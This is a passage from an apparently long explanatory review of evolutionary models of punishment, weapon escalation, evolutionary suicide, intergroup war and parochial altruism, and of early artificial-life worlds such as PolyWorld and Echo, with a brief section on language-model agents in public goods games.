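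When players could see the institutions, a different population evolved. It contained supporters of institutions that fine defectors, and opportunists who cooperate only if such an institution exists. One supporter is enough to establish it. If x is the share of opportunists, their balance with supporters follows from three steps:

1. A supporter always gets cooperation from the group and earns 3 − 1 − 0.7 = 1.3.
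2. An opportunist earns 3 − 1 = 2 if at least one of the other four players is a supporter, and nothing otherwise. Its average payoff is 2(1 − x⁴).
3. The two payoffs are equal when x⁴ = 0.35, which gives x ≈ 0.77.

Supporters therefore make up only 23% of the population, but 73% of groups contain at least one and cooperate. Opportunists are second-order free-riders, but they cannot eliminate the supporters because an opportunist earns nothing in a group without one. A newcomer that funds an antisocial institution cannot spread either. Even if everyone else keeps cooperating, it earns at most 3 − 0.7 − 1.5 = 0.8, because the existing institution fines it for defecting.

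Reputation can serve a similar purpose when individuals do the punishing themselves. If people are known to punish free-riders, others have a reason to cooperate with them, which makes up for some of what they lose by punishing. Hilbe and Traulsen reported in 2012 that sanctions against free-riders could emerge this way without antisocial punishment. This requires reliable information about how people have behaved, which the anonymous students in the 16-society experiment did not have about their punishers.

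Living among neighbours can also help cooperators, despite Rand and colleagues' 2010 result. In Szolnoki and Perc's 2017 spatial model, cooperators could benefit from nearby cooperators. *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* (Ohdaira, 2022) summarises their finding that antisocial punishment does not prevent cooperation if contributions produce enough for clusters of cooperators to survive without punishment. Defectors who punish cooperators can persist only when the returns are low. Whether spatial structure helps therefore depends on how productive cooperation is, and perhaps also on whether killing a neighbour opens up a place for one's own offspring.

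*Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021) showed that cooperation can survive antisocial punishment even in a compulsory game in a well-mixed population without reputations. In the simulations, 10,000 players met in groups of nine, with a mutation rate of 0.001. Cooperators could pay into a fund that punished defectors, and defectors could pay into one that punished cooperators. Each fund also spent part of its money punishing second-order free-riders, who cooperated or defected as its contributors did but did not pay into it.

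Defectors who punish cooperators took over if money in the punishment funds bought large fines but contributions to the public good produced little. If contributions also produced high returns, cooperators who punish defectors took over instead. Very cheap punishment favoured the defectors who punish cooperators. On a grid of 40,000 players, the cooperators who punish defectors won at much lower returns to the public good than in the well-mixed population.

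Salahshour found that cooperation evolved more easily when punishment was more effective, while in Rand and Nowak's model cooperation flourished only when punishment was weak. Fines on second-order free-riders, who fail to punish, may explain the difference. None of Rand and Nowak's 24 strategies can punish somebody for failing to punish, whereas in Salahshour's model neither kind of punishment evolved unless the funds spent enough on these fines.

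Punishing cooperators might sometimes even help cooperation. *The social benefits of "anti-social" punishment* describes a model in which players who cooperate only under certain conditions punish those who always cooperate, which helps sustain cooperation. Players who always cooperate may pose the same danger as the mice in Maynard Smith and Price's contest, which gave aggressive strategies a chance to spread.

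### Punishment among language models

In human experiments, the option to punish usually raises contributions. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found no such increase in groups of AI agents. The study tested twelve language models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Four copies of a model played ten rounds with the same endowment, return on contributions and cost of punishment as in the experiment by Herrmann and colleagues.

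The option to punish lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53% of the endowment. In the median model, agents bought punishment in 97% of runs. Contributions fell most in the models whose agents spent the most on punishment, and did not change in the two models whose agents never bought any.

We would expect this pattern if agents often punished contributors, but indiscriminate punishment could also produce it. Many of the groups also had little free-riding to correct. Without punishment, seven of the eleven models with complete results contributed more in the last round than in the first, while people usually contribute less as the game goes on.

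These agents also did not evolve their behaviour in the game, since no strategy was copied or discarded according to its payoff. Their choices came from their training and instructions, and small changes to the instructions could have large effects. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

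## Can selection for competitive strength drive a population extinct?

The replicator equation and the Moran process track only the shares of competing strategies. Hawks may take over in these models and earn very low payoffs, but the population cannot die out. To find out whether fighting could wipe out a species, biologists need a model in which births and deaths can change the population's size.

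Natural selection can produce harmful traits, although Darwin believed it "will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself". Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, credit J. B. S. Haldane with explaining in 1932 how this happens. A tall tree gets more light and shades its neighbours, so selection favours height. But growing wood takes energy that could have gone into seeds, and once every tree is taller, none gets more light than before. The forest produces fewer seeds, and if this continues the trees may die out.

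Selection does not raise average growth in the long run either. When a population holds a steady size, births balance deaths, so its average growth rate is zero. After a better competitor spreads and the population settles again, the average growth rate returns to zero, but the new steady size can be larger or smaller than the old one.

### Adaptive dynamics

Height and weapons vary by degree, so a short list of strategies such as hawk and dove describes them poorly. Biologists usually study such traits with a method called adaptive dynamics, which works in three steps:

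1. Give every animal the same trait value x, and let the population settle at its equilibrium size N(x).
2. Add a rare mutant with a slightly different value y, and calculate its growth rate f(y, x). Mutants are too few to affect conditions, so these depend only on the residents.
3. If f(y, x) is positive, the mutant spreads and usually replaces the residents. The population settles at a new size, and the next mutant appears.

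The slope of f as y increases from x shows which way the trait will evolve. The method assumes that mutations have small effects and are so rare that the population settles before the next one arrives.

### When weapons cost growth

Kisdi (1999), in *Evolutionary Branching under Asymmetric Competition*, applied this method to traits such as weapons, which help an animal only if it has more of them than its rivals. Suppose an unarmed animal's growth rate without competitors is 1, and each unit of weapons lowers it by 0.1. Competition from equally armed rivals lowers it by another 1 for every 1,000 of them. With N in thousands, the population settles at

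N = 1 − 0.1x

A mutant with slightly more weapons than the residents pays the extra cost but suffers less from competition. If each extra unit reduces the harm from each rival by half, at least for small differences, the mutant's growth rate changes by

−0.1 + 0.5N

per extra unit. In an unarmed population of 1,000, this is 0.4, so weapons spread. When animals carry four units, the population has fallen to 600 and the gain from extra weapons to 0.2. The escalation halts at eight units, with 200 animals left. By then animals have so few rivals that extra weapons are no longer worth their cost.

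More effective weapons leave fewer survivors. If, for small differences in weaponry, an extra unit of weaponry removed all the harm from rivals instead of half, the escalation would stop at a population of 100 animals. Geritz and Kisdi (2007) point out in *Evolutionary Arms Race and Disarmament* that unarmed animals would grow fastest and be most numerous, but an unarmed population cannot keep armed mutants out.

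Evolution sometimes resumes after this halt. Kisdi found that the population can split in two if being slightly better armed than a rival helps more than being slightly worse armed hurts. In one example, one group kept roughly the same weapons while the other evolved to carry fewer. The second group lost more contests but was less burdened by its weapons.

### Escalation without a halt

In the example above, each unit of weapons reduces an animal's growth rate without competitors by a larger share than the last. The first unit takes 10% of it, the eighth takes a third of what is left, and a ninth would take half. In 1994, Matsuda and Abrams showed what can happen when costs do not catch up with benefits in this way. In their model, as Dieckmann and Ferrière describe it, larger animals suffer less from competition, but the environment can support fewer of them.

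Suppose each extra unit of size reduces the number of animals the environment can support by 10%. A mutant one unit larger than the residents spreads if its size reduces the competition it suffers by more than 10%. If this remains true at every size, the animals keep evolving to be larger. A population of 1,000 falls to about 350 after size has increased by ten units, 120 after twenty, and one after 66.

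Matsuda and Abrams called this "runaway evolution to self-extinction", although in their equations the population only approaches zero. In a real population, chance would eventually kill the last few animals, and Mathias and Kisdi later produced such extinctions by simulating individual animals. Evolution may also slow as the population shrinks, because fewer animals produce fewer mutants.

### Why extinction usually needs a sudden collapse

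Evolutionary suicide occurs when adaptations that benefit the individuals carrying them drive their population extinct. Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, worked out when this can happen without chance events in a wide class of models. One condition, known from earlier work, is that the population must collapse suddenly at some value of the evolving trait.

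The first weapons example shows why a gradual decline is not enough to cause extinction. The population would reach zero at ten units of weapons. Just before that point, however, an animal would have almost no rivals, so its weapons would reduce its growth while giving it almost no advantage. Selection would then favour fewer weapons and move the population away from extinction.

A sudden collapse removes this protection. Many animals breed poorly when they are rare, for example because they cannot find mates. Ecologists call this an Allee effect, and Gyllenberg and Parvinen's model includes one. As a simple example, suppose an animal's birth rate is bN/(1 + N), where N is again in thousands and b is the rate when mates are plentiful. Its death rate is 1 + N. Each unit of weapons lowers b by 0.2 and, as before, halves the harm from each less armed rival when the difference in weapons is small.

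| Weapons | Birth rate when mates are plentiful (b) | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3,730 |
| 5 | 5 | 2,620 |
| 9 | 4.2 | 1,560 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,000 |
| More than 10 | Below 4 | 0 |

At ten units of weaponry there are still 1,000 rivals, enough that a mutant with slightly more weaponry gains 0.4 in growth rate per extra unit and spreads. But a population made up of such mutants cannot replace its dead, so it dies out.

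The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of decline. In Matsuda and Abrams's model, the population keeps shrinking as the animals evolve to be larger, without reaching zero at any particular size, while Gyllenberg and Parvinen's condition applies to extinction at a definite trait value. Matsuda and Abrams also found a case of this second kind in another 1994 paper, where prey evolve their foraging effort until the population collapses. According to Vitale and Kisdi (2018), in *Evolutionary suicide of prey*, this is the earliest example of evolutionary suicide.

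Boldin and Kisdi (2016), in *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation*, found an exception to the rule about sudden collapse. Some diseases, including sexually transmitted ones, spread through contacts that hosts seek out even when few hosts remain. Competition between strains therefore need not weaken as hosts become rare, and the strains can evolve until hosts and disease decline smoothly to extinction. By the same reasoning, animals that sought each other out to fight even when few were left could go extinct in the same way.

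Competition can drive a population extinct even when rivals never fight. In a model from *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013), selection always favours consumers that harvest a shared resource more intensively, until the resource collapses and the consumers die out. In one version, the numbers of consumers and resource oscillate more and more widely before the system collapses.

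### Hawks, doves and nest sites

Fighting changes a population's size, which in turn changes how much an individual gains by fighting. *Nullclines, Subnullclines and the Asymptotic and Transient Attractors in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (Argasinski, Bedi and Broom, 2026) studies this feedback in a Hawk-Dove game with births and deaths. The winner of each contest has F offspring, and the loser of a fight between two hawks dies with probability d. Each newborn tries one of K nest sites at random and dies if the site is occupied.

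If there are n animals, a newborn survives with probability 1 − n/K, so a win produces F(1 − n/K) surviving young on average. Hawks and doves therefore do equally well when the share of hawks is (F/d)(1 − n/K), instead of the standard V/C. Hawks are rare in a crowded population because few sites are free.

Suppose F and d are both 1, which in the standard game would make everyone a hawk. Add a background death rate m, from causes such as bad weather, that is the same for hawks and doves. If h is the share of hawks, the balance follows in three steps:

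1. Hawks and doves do equally well when h equals the share of free nest sites.
2. Each animal then has h/2 surviving young on average. Its risk of death is h²/2 from fighting plus m from other causes, so the population is steady when h/2 = h²/2 + m.
3. The solutions are h = (1 ± √(1 − 8m))/2. The one with fewer hawks is stable.

| Background death rate | Hawks | Nest sites occupied |
|---|---|---|
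| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.08 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.12 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.125 | 50% | 50% |
| Above 0.125 | Rises towards 100% | Falls to 0% |

Background deaths free nest sites, which makes winning more valuable and increases the share of hawks. The hawks kill each other and free more sites. Above a background death rate of 0.125, this feedback never reaches an equilibrium and the population collapses. Doves alone would still occupy 75% of the sites at that rate and would survive at any rate below 0.5, so between 0.125 and 0.5 the spread of hawks causes the extinction.

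The collapse can be hard to predict. In simulations with a death rate of 0.126, just above the limit, some populations seemed to have stabilised but then declined rapidly.

These results depend on how crowding limits the population. In *Instant cost and delayed reward*, Argasinski, Rudnicki and Szczelina (2026) note that if crowding kills adult hawks and doves equally, it doesn't affect their relative success, and the usual formula for the share of hawks applies. They also found that a stable balance can become unstable when young animals take long enough to mature.

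### Experiments with bacteria

The best experimental evidence comes from *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium that cooperates to survive starvation. Starving cells gather into mounds called fruiting bodies, where a minority become tough spores and many of the others die.

In 2003, Fiegna and Velicer mixed normal strains with cheats, which produce few spores on their own but more than their share in a mixture. They put the mixtures through repeated cycles of starvation and regrowth. Some cheats persisted, others died out while the normal strain survived, and in some mixtures the whole population went extinct. Parvinen and Dieckmann cite this as an experimental case of evolutionary suicide. But because the researchers supplied the cheats, the experiment shows only that selection can spread a strain that drives its population extinct, not how often such a strain would arise and spread in nature.

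Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, found more direct aggression between natural strains. They starved nine strains from distant places, all able to form spores normally, in all 36 possible pairs. Half the pairs produced no more than 50% of the spores expected from how each strain performed alone, and four produced less than 10%. In 20 pairs, both strains did worse than they had alone.

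Which strain won in a mixture depended on how much mixing harmed each strain, not on how well each formed spores alone. One strain cut its competitors' spore production more than a thousandfold on average, while its own changed little.

Fiegna and Velicer repeated one pairing with a fifth as many cells, because the bacteria form spores less efficiently at low density. No spores of either strain survived, although each strain produced many when grown alone at the same density. This resembles the Allee effect in Gyllenberg and Parvinen's model, where harm that a dense population can withstand destroys a sparse one. But the strains were together for only one round of starvation, so neither evolved during the experiment.

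Evidence from wild populations is much weaker. When Parvinen and Dieckmann listed known examples in 2013, all were models except Fiegna and Velicer's 2003 experiment. Natural cases would be hard to identify because an extinct population leaves no living members to test, and disease or habitat loss could often explain its disappearance just as well.

### What can stop the escalation

Any escalation stops once extra weaponry harms its bearer more than it helps. In real animals this must happen eventually, since no deer can carry antlers of unlimited weight, but it saves the population only if it happens in time. In the example with the Allee effect, the population collapses while extra weaponry still benefits the individuals that carry it.

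Poorly armed mutants can also reverse the process. Kisdi notes that much smaller animals can sometimes invade a population of large ones because, although they lose every contest, they avoid the disadvantages of large size. In a 1986 model by Maynard Smith and Brown, such invasions repeatedly reset the escalation to a smaller size. A mutant only slightly smaller than the residents could not invade this way, because it would lose contests and still have most of the disadvantages of large size.

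Genetic variation may only delay extinction. Dieckmann and Ferrière simulated sexually reproducing animals that evolved greater competitive strength until the population died out. When the animals varied widely, the population remained close to extinction for a while, because the deaths of the most extreme individuals left more room for the rest.

Spatial structure can help prevent extinction if groups live so far apart that armed migrants rarely reach an unarmed group, because they will take over any they reach. In the first weapons example, an unarmed group has 1,000 members and a fully armed one 200, so the unarmed group could send out five times as many colonists to places where other groups have died out. But spreading out can also lead to extinction. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe a model in which travel between habitat patches is so risky that selection favours staying at home. Eventually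 too few animals leave to resettle empty patches, and the whole population dies out.

Selection can also act between species. Species whose members escalate conflicts without limit die out more often, which leaves those in which something limits conflict. This may be one reason biologists find so few species driving themselves extinct.

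## Does conflict between groups favour hostility to outsiders?

Fighting among neighbours can ruin a population, but a group that defeats other groups can take their land and fill it with its own young. Darwin thought that tribes with more "courageous, sympathetic and faithful members" would spread and replace other tribes. But a courageous man may die for companions who stay behind and then raise more children than he does.

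### How war can spread a costly trait

Suppose there are two groups of 100. In one, 80% fight for their group, and in the other 20% do, so fighters make up half of the population. Fighting is dangerous, so the share of fighters falls slightly within each group every generation. But if the first group wipes out the second and its offspring fill both territories, the share of fighters in the population rises from 50% to nearly 80%. If both groups had started with 50% fighters, the victory would not have raised the share.

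Selection between groups therefore depends on how much the groups differ. Geneticists measure this with F, the share of all genetic variation that lies between groups rather than within them. F is 0 if every group has the same mix of types and 1 if each group contains only one type. In the example it is 0.36. Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, derived the condition under which war spreads a trait that costs its bearer c but helps the group to win:

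F/(1 − F) > (c − B/n)/B

The number of adults in a group is n, and B is how steeply the members' average fitness rises with the share of altruists, the people who bear the cost c. An altruist is one of the n members and so gets back B/n, which leaves a net cost of c − B/n. In Bowles's model, the winner of a war doubles in size and the loser disappears, so B = 2ks, where k is the chance of a war in each generation and s is how steeply the chance of winning rises with the share of altruists.

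Bowles applied the formula to three hunter-gatherer groups in Arnhem Land, northern Australia, where F is about 0.04. He took n to be 26. Nobody can measure s for such groups, so he assumed a value of 2, meaning that one more percentage point of altruists adds two points to the chance of winning. The average group wins half its wars, so k is twice the share of deaths that war causes.

| | Deaths from war | Largest cost at which the trait spreads |
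|---|---|---|
| **Murngin** | 20.7% | 13.3% of fitness |
| **Tiwi** | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| **Anbara** | 4.5% | 2.9% |

Without competition between groups, even the lowest of these costs, 3%, would cut the share of altruists from 90% to 10% in about 150 generations.

However, the calculation assumes that people were already at war with their neighbours. It shows that self-sacrifice could have spread under those conditions, but it doesn't explain why people would have become hostile to outsiders.

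### When war itself evolves

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, let the amount of war evolve too. Each person in their simulation is either altruistic or not, and either tolerant of outsiders or "parochial", meaning hostile to them. Separate genes control the two traits, so there are four types. Only parochial altruists fight, because the others are tolerant of outsiders or unwilling to risk death for their group.

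The population consists of 20 groups with 26 adults each. Every generation goes through these steps:

1. Each group meets another. The meeting is peaceful with a probability equal to the share of tolerant people in one group times the share in the other. Otherwise it is hostile.
2. A hostile meeting becomes a war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. Evenly matched groups therefore avoid war.
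3. In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. The side with more fighters either wins or draws. If it wins, it also kills some of the surviving losers, in a proportion equal to 2.5 times the difference in the shares of fighters.
4. The winners' offspring fill the empty places in both groups.
5. Each altruist pays 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the whole group shares. If the meeting was peaceful, tolerant people also gain from contact with tolerant outsiders.
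6. People have children in proportion to their payoffs, and a quarter of the children move to a randomly chosen group.

Suppose 70% of one group are fighters and 20% are tolerant, while 40% of the other are fighters and 50% are tolerant. Their meeting has a 90% chance of being hostile, and a hostile meeting leads to war 30% of the time, so the chance of war is 27%. If the stronger group wins, it loses about 10% of its members and the weaker group loses about 76%.

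Over many thousands of generations, the population spent most of its time near one of two states:

| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruists** | About 15% | About 85% |
| **Parochials** | About 15% | About 85% |
| **Parochial altruists** | 4% | About 67% |
| **Hostile meetings** | 24% | About 75% |

Neither parochialism nor altruism spreads without the other. Parochial people who are not altruists lose the benefits of peaceful contact and never fight, while tolerant altruists make sacrifices for benefits that others share. When enough people have both traits, their groups conquer others. The groups they fight usually include fewer parochial altruists, so most of the people killed lack the two genes. Spite requires a similar condition, negative relatedness, in which victims are less likely than average to share the actor's genes.

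Chance occasionally moved the population from one state to the other, sometimes in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. War was most common when parochial altruists made up between 40% and 70% of the population. Above 70%, most groups were too evenly matched to fight, although they remained hostile. In the warlike state, war killed 3.6% of the population per generation.

Some of Choi and Bowles's assumptions make their result harder to get. In their model, the genes for altruism and hostility to outsiders are inherited independently, and altruistic groups do not grow faster in peacetime. But the link between the two traits is partly built in, because selfish people cannot fight for plunder and tolerant altruists cannot defend their homes.

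### Starting wars and winning them

Lehmann and Feldman's *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery* (2008) presents a mathematical model of two separate traits in men. Belligerence makes a man's group more likely to attack another, and bravery makes it more likely to win. Both traits reduce the man's own fitness.

Selection on bravery was at least twice as strong as selection on belligerence. Bravery helps a group both when it attacks and when it defends itself, while belligerence helps only if the group attacks and wins.

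Suppose each group has 50 men and 50 women, 10% of young people move to another group, attackers win half their battles, and victors completely replace the losers. Suppose also that a trait would raise the group's chance of attacking by ten percentage points if every man had it. Under Lehmann and Feldman's formula, the trait spreads if it lowers each man's fitness by less than about 1%. A trait that raised the chance of winning by the same amount could spread even if it lowered his fitness by up to about 4% in each battle. If 25% of young people move, these limits fall to about 0.3% and 1.4%.

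These limits may be too generous, because fathers in the model determine how their sons behave. A father loses less by risking a son's life than the son does. Lehmann and Feldman thought that selection for bravery might be only half as strong if sons decided for themselves.

In this model, men can benefit from conquest by gaining mates or by gaining land on which their female relatives can raise children. Either benefit can be enough for belligerence and bravery to evolve. *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery* (Lehmann, 2011) added a version in which the victors take resources that let their own group grow for a time, instead of moving into the losers' territory.

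Lehmann and Feldman also disagreed with Choi and Bowles about why such traits evolve. Choi and Bowles had argued that kinship was not involved, because people mated at random within fairly large groups and often moved between them. Lehmann and Feldman found that selection for belligerence was much weaker when they set relatedness within groups to zero. The disagreement is partly about what "kinship" means. When few people move between groups, members of the same group are more genetically alike than members of different groups, even if they are not close family. F measures this resemblance, and Bowles later described his condition as a counterpart of Hamilton's rule for kin.

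### Favouring one's own kind without war

Groups can also come to treat outsiders worse without war. In a simulation that Hammond and Axelrod published in 2006, agents live on a grid and each carries one of four visible tags, such as colours. Each agent inherits its tag and two rules, which determine whether it helps neighbours with the same tag and whether it helps neighbours with a different tag. The four possible strategies are to help all neighbours, none, only those with the same tag, or only those with a different tag.

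An agent starts each round with a 12% chance of reproducing. Giving help lowers this by one percentage point, and receiving help raises it by three. Offspring appear next to their parents, so neighbours are often relatives with the same tag and the same rules. Agents that helped only those with their own tag grew to about three-quarters of the population, compared with the one-quarter expected by chance.

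The advantage of this strategy is clearest where two clusters with different tags meet. If agents in one cluster help everyone and agents in the other help only their own kind, an agent from the first loses one point when it meets a neighbour across the border, and the neighbour gains three. The second cluster then tends to expand into the empty sites between them.

These agents never attack anyone. They treat outsiders worse only by refusing to help them, which spares the agents the sacrifice of helping, so their behaviour is neither aggressive nor spiteful. The model explains favouritism towards one's own group, but does little to explain why anyone would make a sacrifice to harm another.

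*The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, which generalised Hammond and Axelrod's model, found that more cooperation evolved when the model had no groups. This suggests that cooperation depended mainly on agents interacting with nearby relatives and did not require favouritism. The results also depended on assumptions about the geography of the grid.

### How much war was there?

In the models of war, selection favours fighting for the group only when there is enough conflict to outweigh the advantage of staying out of it. Bowles collected estimates of deaths in war from 15 archaeological studies and eight studies of more recent hunter-gatherers. On average, war caused 14% of adult deaths, about four times the 3.6% of the population that died in war each generation in Choi and Bowles's warlike state.

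The estimates behind this average vary widely. At one burial site in Nubia, 12,000 to 14,000 years old, war caused an estimated 46% of deaths, compared with 3% at another nearby. A site in Niger showed no deaths from war.

Bowles acknowledged that the archaeological record could make killing between groups look more or less common than it was. Many hunter-gatherers did not bury their dead, and archaeologists may be more likely to publish signs of violence than their absence. They often cannot tell from a skeleton whether the killer came from another group or the victim's own. But many wounds leave no trace on bone. When US Army surgeons treated arrow wounds in the nineteenth century, fewer than a third of the arrows had struck bone.

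Some traits can spread with less war than others. Bowles considered an altruistic warrior who, like everyone else, dies if his group loses a war, but also has a one in five chance of dying if it wins. If war causes 14% of deaths, this extra risk reduces his fitness by 2.8%. Halving the amount of war would halve both this reduction and the benefit to his group, so by Bowles's formula the trait would spread more slowly but still spread. Traits that also reduce fitness in peacetime, such as a hostility that prevents trade, need more war to spread.

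### How little migration do the results need?

Migration is a problem for all these models of war because it makes groups more alike. Choi and Bowles found that both war deaths and the share of parochial altruists fell as migration or group size increased. Their results were less sensitive to the costs and benefits of altruism within the group.

*Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) tested competition between groups under a wider range of conditions. Pairs of players took turns giving each other part of their endowment, and each gift doubled in value. Groups with more resources were more likely to defeat others. Each group had 24 members, and either 8 or 16 of them moved to another group every generation.

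Competition between groups supported cooperation within them only when migration was at the lower rate, small differences in resources strongly affected which group won, and the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until it competed. If people moved after cooperating but before the contest, they took those gains with them, sometimes to a rival group.

Even the lower rate, a third of the group, is higher than the quarter that Choi and Bowles assumed, so this was a demanding test. It also concerned cooperation rather than war, since the players could not attack anyone and the contests between groups happened whether or not the players were hostile. But it revealed a problem that also applies to war. A group that conquers its neighbours may soon be competing with its own descendants, who are just as cooperative, so its cooperation no longer gives it an advantage. Efferson and colleagues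 concluded that we need to know which groups fought each other in ancient wars and who died, as well as how many people died.

Cooperation evolved much more reliably when the same members of a group also met repeatedly. Players then gave generously to members of their own group and returned more than they received. They gave little to outsiders and returned less than they received, but still cooperated to some extent. Selection on behaviour towards outsiders was weak because those encounters contributed little to fitness. Competition between groups in this model therefore left players less cooperative with outsiders than with their own group, but not hostile to them.

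### Do altruism and hostility go together in people?

Efferson and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran the game with people from two groups in Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka. An earlier experiment there, which Choi and Bowles cite, found behaviour closer to hostility. People could pay to punish someone who had been ungenerous to a member of their own language group, and they punished outsiders significantly more than insiders. The punishment cost the target three times as much as it cost the punisher, so punishing an outsider left the punisher's group better off relative to the other group.

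If Choi and Bowles are right, people who make sacrifices for their own group should also tend to be hostile to outsiders. *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism* describes the evidence for this as mixed in both small-scale and industrialised societies. In *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) still considered it unclear whether the models describe people's preferences in real conflicts. To test this, they developed psychological measures and used them in five studies, with 1,121 participants from groups whose conflicts varied in intensity.

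## What happened when early artificial worlds let agents fight?

Choi and Bowles decided in advance what form aggression could take in their simulation of war. In the 1990s, artificial-life researchers had built worlds that left more of this to evolution. Some, such as Tierra, contained only competing programs. PolyWorld, Echo and Sugarscape contained simulated creatures that gathered food and could kill each other. What each world shows about the evolution of aggression depends on how much of the behaviour its designers wrote by hand.

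| | Fixed by the designers | Free to evolve |
|---|---|---|
| **PolyWorld** | A fight action, its energy cost and how much damage it does | Bodies, and the layout of the brains that control when to fight |
| **Echo** | How a fight is decided and what the winner gets | Which agents attack which others |
| **Sugarscape** | The complete rule for when to attack | Nothing about when to attack |
| **Sugarscape-style world with language models** | The option to attack and the instructions | Nothing, since the models were trained beforehand |

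### PolyWorld

Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior* (1994) describes PolyWorld, a flat world where food grows in random places and a few hundred creatures search for it. Each creature sees a strip of coloured pixels and has a brain of up to about 200 simulated neurons. Seven of them control its actions, including eating, mating, moving and fighting.

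A creature's genes determine its size, strength, top speed and the general layout of its brain. The brain's connections start at random strengths and change as the creature learns. A creature can therefore inherit a tendency to fight only indirectly, through its brain's layout.

An attack works as follows:

1. The attacker must overlap its victim, and the activity of its fight neuron must exceed a threshold. The victim does not have to fight.
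2. The damage depends on how active the fight neuron is, and on the attacker's health, strength and size.
3. The victim loses this amount from its health energy, one of its two energy stores, and dies if none is left.
4. The carcass becomes food worth whatever was in the victim's other store, its food energy, which attacks do not reduce.

Suppose a creature has 40 units of health energy and 70 of food energy. An attack that removes all 40 units of health energy kills it and leaves food worth 70. If the attack removes only 30, the creature survives, and the attacker has used energy fighting without getting anything to eat. Even after a kill, another creature may reach the carcass first.

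Many populations of random creatures cannot sustain themselves. When numbers fell too low, the program added new random creatures or bred from those that had scored best for eating, mating, moving, living out their full lifespan and dying with energy to spare. Fighting earned no points. Once the creatures bred fast enough to maintain their numbers, the program stopped intervening, and selection depended only on survival and reproduction.

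Yaeger saw four ways of life evolve:

- "Frenetic joggers" ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate. They met enough food and partners by accident to survive.
- "Indolent cannibals" stayed close to their parents and offspring. They mated with, fought, killed and ate each other.
- "Edge runners" circled the edge of the world, where they found mates and the carcasses of other runners.
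- "Dervishes" evolved in a world where any creature that went over the edge died. They turned rapidly, which kept them away from the edge but still brought them into contact with food and each other.

Yaeger's tests suggest that the cannibals in PolyWorld benefited mainly from having mates close by, rather than from killing for food. They were most common in early versions, where newborns received energy that their parents did not have to supply. When Yaeger made parents supply it, cannibals appeared only occasionally, near the corners of the world. Cannibals still evolved when he stopped carcasses from turning into food. The advantage of nearby mates does not explain the fighting, since a creature that killed its neighbours in that version gained no food and had fewer potential mates. Perhaps fighting reduced reproduction too little for selection to eliminate it.

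Among the dervishes, waves of more and less fighting spread through the populations for hundreds of generations. Yaeger could watch this on screen because creatures turn redder as their fight neurons become more active. Creatures in the same population tended to settle on similar levels of fighting. This reminded Yaeger of tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying an opponent's last move, but neighbours could also behave alike because they are related.

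In other runs, some creatures fled when attacked and others fought back. Fighting back uses less energy than fighting all the time, and it resembles the Retaliator strategy that Maynard Smith and Price designed by hand. In PolyWorld, it evolved even though the fight neuron had no built-in connection to being attacked.

Yaeger described these behaviours from observation and did not report how often creatures fought. The program also changed throughout the work, so the early runs would be hard to reproduce exactly. Some later work with PolyWorld focused on brains instead of fighting. *Polyworld Movies* describes a run in which brain complexity grew to about three times the highest level in an earlier set of runs, but the agents still never paid much attention to food.

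### Echo

John Holland designed Echo as a general model of ecosystems. *The Ecology of Echo* (Hraber, Jones and Forrest, 1997) describes a version in which an agent's genome is a string of letters, and the letters are also the resources that agents need. To reproduce, an agent must collect enough of each letter to copy its genome. It can gather letters from its surroundings, trade for them or take them by killing another agent. The winner of a fight takes all the loser's letters, both those in its genome and those it had stored.

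Each agent has visible tags and hidden conditions. Agent A attacks agent B if A's combat condition matches the beginning of B's offence tag, so an agent with the condition "ab" attacks any agent whose offence tag begins with "ab". Shorter conditions make agents more aggressive. With a four-letter alphabet, a one-letter condition matches a quarter of random tags, and an empty condition matches all of them. Mutations can change a condition's letters or its length, so evolution can alter whom an agent attacks and how often. Because conditions are hidden, an agent can look dangerous but be unwilling to fight.

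Once A attacks, the outcome depends on two calculations:

1. The program compares each agent's offence tag with the other's defence tag and awards points from a table that the researchers supply. If A gets 6 points and B gets 2, A has a 6/8 = 75% chance of winning a fight.
2. B can flee before the fight starts. Its chance of doing so equals its chance of losing, which is also 75%.

A therefore kills B in 0.25 × 0.75 = 19% of such attacks, and B kills A in 6%. If the two were equally strong, each would die in 25% of attacks. Under this rule, weak agents are safer than equally matched ones because they flee more often.

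Hraber and colleagues started with three hand-designed types of agent, based on real insects. Flies attacked caterpillars, ants attacked flies, and ants traded with caterpillars. The researchers therefore set the initial pattern of aggression, but mutation could change it. The flies attacked agents with the offence tag "d", which the caterpillars carried, and the ants used the same tag to recognise trading partners. A caterpillar whose tag mutated to "b" would escape the flies but lose its trade with the ants.

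Hraber and colleagues counted the species in Echo, treating each distinct genome as a species. They ran worlds of 1, 4, 16 and 64 sites, with 20 runs for each combination of settings. For comparison, they ran a neutral version in which chance decided whether two agents fought, traded or mated. After 10,000 cycles, quadrupling the area multiplied the number of species by about 3.6 in Echo and 2.6 in the neutral version. On real islands, the figure is typically about 1.4.

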